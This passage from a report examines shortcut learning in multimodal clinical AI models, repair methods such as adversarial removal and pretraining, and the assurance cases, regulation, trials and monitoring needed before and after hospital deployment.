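Deleting the age field lowers the shortcut's accuracy by only six points. In a hospital where heart failure is unrelated to age, the shortcut's accuracy would be 50% with or without the field. Notes make the problem worse in a fused model, because they often begin with the patient's age and sex.

### When the attribute is a real risk factor

Deletion can do harm even when it succeeds. In another invented example, 20% of older patients and 5% of younger patients have pneumonia, and the two groups are the same size. An ambiguous shadow on the lung is three times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without, at any age. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities for patients with the shadow:

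| Patient | Model that knows age | Model that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 43% | 30% |
| Younger | 14% | 30% |

If doctors treat only patients whose predicted risk is above 35%, using the model without age would leave all older patients with the shadow untreated, including the 43 in every 100 who have pneumonia.

Brown and colleagues make the same point about breast cancer, which is more common in women, and melanoma, which is more common in people with lighter skin. But a model that gives sex or skin color too much weight will miss breast cancer in men and melanoma in people with dark skin. They therefore count the use of such an attribute as a shortcut only if it affects fairness without considerably improving accuracy.

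### Adversarial removal

Gradient reversal is a form of adversarial removal, in which one part of the network learns to predict the attribute while the encoder learns to prevent it. It roughly halved the unfairness in Brown and colleagues' skewed data, with a slight loss of accuracy. In the original data, it improved fairness slightly but lowered accuracy. For enlarged hearts, some models were fairer than the ordinary model and just as accurate.

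For effusion, balancing the ages in the training data worked better than gradient reversal. The models were fairer, and their AUROC was 0.883, compared with 0.882 for models trained on the original data. Balancing requires enough patients in every combination of age and disease, and someone has to know which attribute to balance.

Brown and colleagues tested on held-out patients from the same collections, so their results do not show what happens at a new hospital. Cajas and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yuzhe Yang and others in which models that encoded less demographic information tended to perform better across institutions. They also cite work on word embeddings in which the attribute was still easy to recover after it had supposedly been removed. An auditor should therefore look for the attribute again after the repair, using a different detector from the one the encoder was trained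 against.

### Pretraining on another disease

Jabbour and colleagues proposed a fix that does not require the developer to know the shortcut. Developers first train an encoder to recognise a disease that is not linked to the misleading attribute, such as age. They then freeze the encoder and train only the last layer, which has about a thousand weights, on the disease of interest. For example, an encoder that learned to detect fluid in the lungs for pneumonia can reuse this feature for heart failure, and learning about age would not have helped it detect pneumonia.

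To test this, the team built a separate, extreme training set for each attribute, in which the attribute matched the heart failure label perfectly. In the age set, for example, every patient with heart failure was 63 or older and every other patient was younger. Among the 111 test patients, the attributes were not linked to heart failure in this way. The table gives the AUROC for heart failure with each training set.

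| Training | Age | Sex | Obesity | Race | Pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chest X-ray pretraining, all layers | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Public X-rays, then all layers | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Public X-rays, then last layer | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Public X-rays and pneumonia, then last layer | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The full method did better than ordinary training for all five attributes, but much of the gain came from pretraining on two large public collections. The pneumonia step added between 0 and 0.06, and differences of that size are uncertain with only 111 test patients.

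The repair also removed only part of the shortcut. When the training data linked heart failure to sex, the repaired model's score still identified the patient's sex better (AUROC 0.84, down from 0.92) than it identified heart failure (0.73). In another experiment, the team linked heart failure to an easily detected image filter. The AUROC was 0.53 with ordinary training, 0.69 with the repair and 0.82 with training data that had no such link.

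The later Michigan fusion model also had a frozen encoder pretrained on public radiographs, but it still used pacemakers to predict heart failure. Public collections can contain the same links as the hospital's own data, and this repair becomes less effective as the link in the pretraining task grows stronger. All the patients in the heart failure tests came from one hospital, so the repair's effect at new sites is unknown.

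### Rewarding answers that depend on the image

InfoReg and AUG make a network learn more from a neglected image encoder, but neither checks whether it learns the disease or the scanner. A training method from July 2026 targets the answers of a vision-language model instead. Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, pair each training image with a hard negative, a very similar image that has a different correct answer. The model earns the reward

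r = 1 if the answer is correct, + 0.5 if the answer changes with the hard negative

A correct answer scores 1 if it stays the same and 1.5 if it changes, so ignoring the image lowers the score. But a wrong answer that changes also scores 0.5. The different correct answer also appears to belong to the other image's question. If so, the correct answer to the original question may not have changed.

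The team applied the method to Qwen2.5-VL-7B and called the result CORAL. On 400 questions, they compared CORAL with the original model and with a version that other researchers had trained on medical images by rewarding only correct answers. Shuffling cuts the image into patches and rearranges them at random.

| Measure | Original | Rewarded for correct answers | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, real image | 56.5% | 58.8% | 63.3% |
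| Accuracy, shuffled image | 43.8% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| Accuracy, no image | 34.5% | 54.8% | 50.8% |
| Same answer after shuffling | 51.8% | 60.3% | 69.8% |
| Wrong with real image, right with shuffled | 14.0% | 13.3% | 6.0% |

CORAL is more accurate than the original model, with a 95% confidence interval for the gain of 0.75 to 12.5 points. The evidence that it uses the image more is much weaker. Its accuracy without an image rose by 16 points, more than twice the gain with the real image. It also kept the same answer more often than the original model when the images were shuffled, which Zafar and colleagues acknowledge is unfavourable. The advantage of a real image over a shuffled one grew from 12.8 to 16.5 points, but this increase could be due to chance.

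They put more weight on the last row, which they call the visual hallucination rate. It counts answers that are wrong with one image and right with another. The rate fell from 14% to 6%, but partly because CORAL changes its answers less often. Among changed answers, it fell from 29% to 20%, a proportionally smaller improvement. The main comparison also leaves out the hard-negative swap that the training rewarded, and it has no version trained identically without the extra 0.5.

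Three of the four question sets also supplied training images. On the fourth, VQA-RAD, accuracy rose by six points, with a confidence interval from −6 to +18. The study did not test CORAL on data from a new hospital or on records that contradict the image, so it is unknown whether the method would stop a model from following a mistaken note.

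## What evidence is needed before and after a hospital deploys such a model?

Audits find only some shortcuts, and training only partly removes them, so a hospital has to decide whether the evidence for an imperfect model is good enough. An assurance case sets out the reasons for that decision. It consists of a claim about what is safe, for whom and under what conditions; evidence, such as test results and procedures; and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers have long written such cases for nuclear plants and railways.

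### An assurance case for a model with three inputs

Suppose an emergency department wants to use a joint fusion model that combines a chest radiograph, notes and vital signs to predict which adults will need breathing support within 24 hours. The main claim might be that using the model alongside ordinary assessment does not delay treatment for patients with respiratory failure. That claim depends on several smaller ones, each of which a specific finding could refute.

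| Smaller claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every input exists when the model runs | Timestamps and authors | Some notes date from after treatment began |
| The model uses signs of disease in the radiograph | Matched tests and image swaps | Opposite-label swaps change no more answers than same-label swaps |
| The probabilities are accurate for every accepted combination of inputs | Accuracy and calibration for each combination | Patients without a radiograph have twice the predicted risk |
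| Staff respond well to right and wrong predictions | A study in live use | Falsely low scores delay treatment |
| The hospital will notice when conditions change | A monitoring plan and a person with authority to switch the model off | A new note template goes live without a retest |

The third claim needs the most data. Each of the three inputs can be present or missing, which gives seven patterns with at least one input present. In a hypothetical test of 4,000 patients, 10% develop respiratory failure and the model detects about 80% of those cases. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for that detection rate.

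| Inputs available | Patients | Patients with respiratory failure | Interval around 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 2,400 | 240 | 74% to 85% |
| Notes and vital signs | 1,000 | 100 | 71% to 87% |
| Radiograph and vital signs | 300 | 30 | 63% to 90% |
| Vital signs | 150 | 15 | 55% to 93% |
| Radiograph and notes | 100 | 10 | 49% to 94% |
| Notes | 40 | 4 | Too few to estimate |
| Radiograph | 10 | 1 | Too few to estimate |

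A test of 4,000 patients therefore supports the claim reasonably well for only two of the seven patterns of available inputs. Deleting inputs from complete records would provide more cases, but it simulates a server failure rather than a doctor's decision to skip the radiograph. The hospital could instead narrow the claim and show no score for the rare patterns.

*The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis* (Nawaz, Edinat and colleagues, 2026) lists robustness as an advantage of multimodal models, because one modality can compensate when another is noisy or missing. This claim needs to be tested in an assurance case, since Caruso and colleagues found that a badly chosen placeholder for a missing input can ruin a model's use of the remaining inputs.

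### When every part passes and the whole fails

A change in hospital routine can break a fused model while each of its parts still works. In a simplified example, I is 1 if the radiograph shows a shadow, and N is 1 if the notes say "breathing comfortably". The fused model has learned

log-odds of respiratory failure = −2 + 2I − 2IN

Suppose a shadow on an image raises a model's predicted risk from 12% to 50%, unless the notes contain the phrase "breathing comfortably". The hospital introduces a note template that inserts this phrase by default, and busy staff often leave it in. The image encoder still detects the shadow and the text encoder still reads the phrase correctly, so both pass when tested separately. But the shadow no longer raises the predicted risk for any patient whose notes contain the default phrase.

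New equipment can have the same effect. A new monitor might average oxygen readings over a longer period. Each reading would be accurate, but the brief dips that the model had learned to combine with a hazy radiograph would disappear. A new scanner could shift the image vector slightly, but enough to change how much weight the later layers give it. After any such change, the hospital needs to retest the whole model on recent patients.

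### What US rules cover

In the United States, a model's inputs largely determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some decision-support software, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. Software does not qualify if it analyses a medical image or a pattern of repeated measurements, such as hourly pulse oximetry. But a single blood pressure reading or a radiologist's written report counts as ordinary medical information.

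The radiograph alone would make the emergency department's model a device, and so would its series of vital signs or its urgent purpose. The guidance has no separate rules for combinations of modalities, since one image is enough to make the whole function a device.

The FDA regulates software that analyses text more leniently than software that analyses images. It does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft summary with a specific diagnostic recommendation, provided that a clinician reviews the draft and the software meets the other conditions. If the same software also analyses the image, it remains under FDA oversight. Yet models often find the doctor's conclusion in the text. An expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* warns that clinicians may not catch a language model's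 wrong recommendation.

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance for AI that counts as a device, covering what to submit and how to manage the product throughout its life. The draft is not for implementation, according to the Federal Register notice, but manufacturers still need FDA authorisation for devices that require it. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing the guidance is a top priority for fiscal 2027, up from the second tier on an earlier FDA list.

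FDA's final guidance on planned updates, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), covers plans that a manufacturer submits in advance. The manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). For example, it might plan to retrain the image encoder for a new scanner. A hospital's new note template differs because it changes the model's input but not the software, and the manufacturer may not know about it.

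In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI devices. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. According to MedTech Dive, the paper suggests assessing the devices' competence somewhat as examiners assess physicians, because there may be too many possible inputs and outputs to test them all. According to Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach*, this assessment would combine benchmarks with clinical confirmation. Benchmarks for vision-language models would have to be impossible to pass without the image.

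Many fused models come from hospitals rather than companies. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb has proposed that Congress create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. He argues that these models should be neither treated as commercial devices nor left unregulated.

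### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has applied since May 2021. It puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, so an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, including medical devices that need third-party conformity assessment. As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

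The table compares the main texts on the three points that matter most for a fused model. The entries for the FDA draft are based on Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*.

| Text | Explanation | Input data | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA decision-support guidance, for exempt software | The basis of each recommendation, in plain language | Required inputs, their quality, and any missing or corrupted values | Outside its scope |
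| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | Labelling that explains the AI's function and limits | Validation across representative populations | Checks for drift after release |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Instructions and limits of use, with no specific rule on explaining a prediction | Safe operation with any equipment the device is meant to work with | Surveillance throughout the device's life |
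| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Information that lets users interpret the output | Representative data and, where appropriate, input specifications | Automatic logs and a monitoring plan |

Neither EU law sets a separate test for multimodal clinical models. The nearest requirement is the Medical Device Regulation's rule that a device and the equipment it is meant to work with must be safe when used together. That rule might cover a new bedside monitor, but it was not written for a change in how doctors write notes.

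The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are still the basis of medical device law in Great Britain, and they have no separate regime for AI. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had stronger duties to monitor their products. US and UK officials were still discussing better-suited frameworks for generative AI in October 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. However, two NHS standards in England, DCB0129 and DCB0160, have long required manufacturers and health organisations to write clinical safety cases, a form of assurance case.

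### What studies should report

Reporting standards list what a paper should disclose, but they do not define what results are good enough. TRIPOD+AI, which Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024, has 27 items for studies that develop or test prediction models. Its items cover how and when researchers measured each input, how they handled missing data, how performance varied between groups, and what users should do when an input is poor or unavailable. For a fused model, a full report would address these points for each modality and each common combination of modalities.

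DECIDE-AI, which Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues published in 2022, is a checklist for small early studies in live care. Its items cover how staff enter the data, how the system handles missing or low-quality inputs, what errors occur and how people use the advice. Neither checklist explicitly requires results for all seven patterns, so a paper could follow both and still report only one overall AUROC.

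### From stored records to real patients

Most published evidence is retrospective, meaning researchers ran the model on stored records. In *Artificial intelligence for pneumonia diagnosis*, Sruthy and Navamani (2026) reviewed 76 studies published since 2023 on single-modality and multimodal models. They name missing modalities, inconsistent evaluation and a lack of external validation among the main barriers to clinical use.

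Retrospective evidence can be much stronger when the records come from randomised trials. ArteraAI's prostate cancer test, which combines digitised biopsy slides with clinical variables such as age and a blood marker level, has such evidence. *Prostate cancer therapy personalization via multi-modal deep learning* (Esteva, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes the underlying model, which was developed with data from 5,654 men in five trials. In held-out patients, the model predicted outcomes 9% to 15% better, in relative terms, than standard risk groups.

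*Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer* (Spratt et al., 2023) tested a related model on 1,594 men whom an earlier trial had randomly assigned to radiotherapy with or without hormone therapy. The model marked 34% of them as likely to benefit from hormone therapy. The therapy reduced the spread of cancer in that group and made no significant difference in the rest. Because treatment was assigned at random, doctors' suspicions about their patients cannot explain the result. The FDA authorised ArteraAI's prostate software in 2025. But the test uses slides and a few variables collected once, so this is weak evidence about models that depend on live notes and vital signs.

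Simulated cases test a different ability. In 2025, Microsoft tested its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, alongside 21 doctors on 304 interactive cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) reports that the system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of the cases, more than four times the doctors' rate.

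This result shows that the system could solve difficult published cases more often than the doctors did. It does not show whether the system would detect that a radiograph belonged to another patient, or whether hospital staff would use its advice well. A simulation cannot measure whether patients recover sooner.

A silent trial is a prospective study in which the model runs on live data from new patients, but staff do not see its predictions. This shows where notes arrive late or images are missing, without affecting care. The next step is a randomised trial, in which staff see the model's predictions for some patients or wards but not others.

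Such trials have been done on a large scale for AI that reads images alone. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers assigned 105,934 women to mammography screening with or without AI support. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, with 44% less reading work for radiologists in the AI group. A comparable trial of the emergency department's model would measure delayed treatments, unneeded treatments and deaths, and would report results separately for patients with missing inputs.

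### Monitoring each input

After deployment, outcomes can take weeks to confirm, so the first warning usually has to come from the inputs. Staff can compare the current values of each modality with those from the validation study. One common measure, the population stability index, sorts values into groups and adds up the changes in their shares:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

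As a rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 indicates a minor change. If the share of patients with a radiograph falls from 70% to 55%, the PSI is 0.097, which counts as minor even though 15 more patients in every 100 now lack an image. A better limit would depend on how much accuracy the model loses when the radiograph is missing. The hospital should also record why images are missing, since a failed server and a change in doctors' habits need different responses.

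Checking each modality separately can miss a serious fault. If a software error attached every radiograph to the wrong patient, the images, notes and vital signs would each look the same as before as a group, because only their pairing would be wrong. To detect this, the hospital could run a small model on each modality and track how often the models' predictions disagree. A sudden rise above the usual rate would be a reason to check the links between records.

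Staff can use confirmed outcomes to check the model's accuracy and calibration for each pattern of inputs, but treatment prompted by the model can change those outcomes. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents respiratory failure, the record will show a high predicted risk and no respiratory failure, so a useful alert will look like a false alarm. Reviewers can reduce this problem by examining a sample of alerts and the treatment that followed.

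### When to fall back to a simpler model

A hospital should decide before deployment what will happen when a check fails.

| Event | Possible response |
|---|---|
| The image server fails | Switch to a tested model for notes and vital signs, and tell users |
| A new note template goes live | Stop using notes until the whole model passes a retest |
| Disagreement rises but no single input has changed | Withhold all scores and check that records match |
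| The only input left is one with too few test cases | Show no score |

The simpler model needs its own calibration and alarm threshold, and it needs testing on patients who lost an input for the same reason. If the software shows no score, it should state that a missing score does not mean low risk. That misreading may explain some of the missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' study of withheld predictions.

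### Explanations or validation?

The case for requiring explanations is that clinicians remain responsible for the decision and need grounds for rejecting bad advice. FDA applies this reasoning when deciding which software is exempt. In one of its examples, a program trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It does not qualify for the exemption, partly because clinicians cannot see which inputs it considered or which variables most influenced its recommendation. An explanation might also reveal that a prediction was based on another patient's note, an error that cannot be detected from average accuracy.

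Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current methods cannot reliably explain individual predictions, and that thorough validation protects patients better. London (2019) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* that doctors have often used effective treatments before anyone understood how they worked, as they did with aspirin for decades.

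The comparison with aspirin is limited because a fused model's inputs change with each new scanner, note template and testing habit, whereas a tablet's contents are the same in every hospital. Validation therefore supports using a model only while conditions stay close to those in which it was tested. However, the trials so far give little reason to expect heatmaps or written rationales to alert clinicians when conditions change.

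Requiring a record of the inputs is easier to justify than requiring an explanation of the model's reasoning. The screen could show that the radiograph is from yesterday, the notes end at 2 pm and the oxygen reading is missing. Staff can check these details against the patient's record, which they can't do with a heatmap. The details would not reveal whether the model relies on a shortcut, but a nurse who knows that doctors drained the patient's lung this morning would see that the radiograph is out of date.
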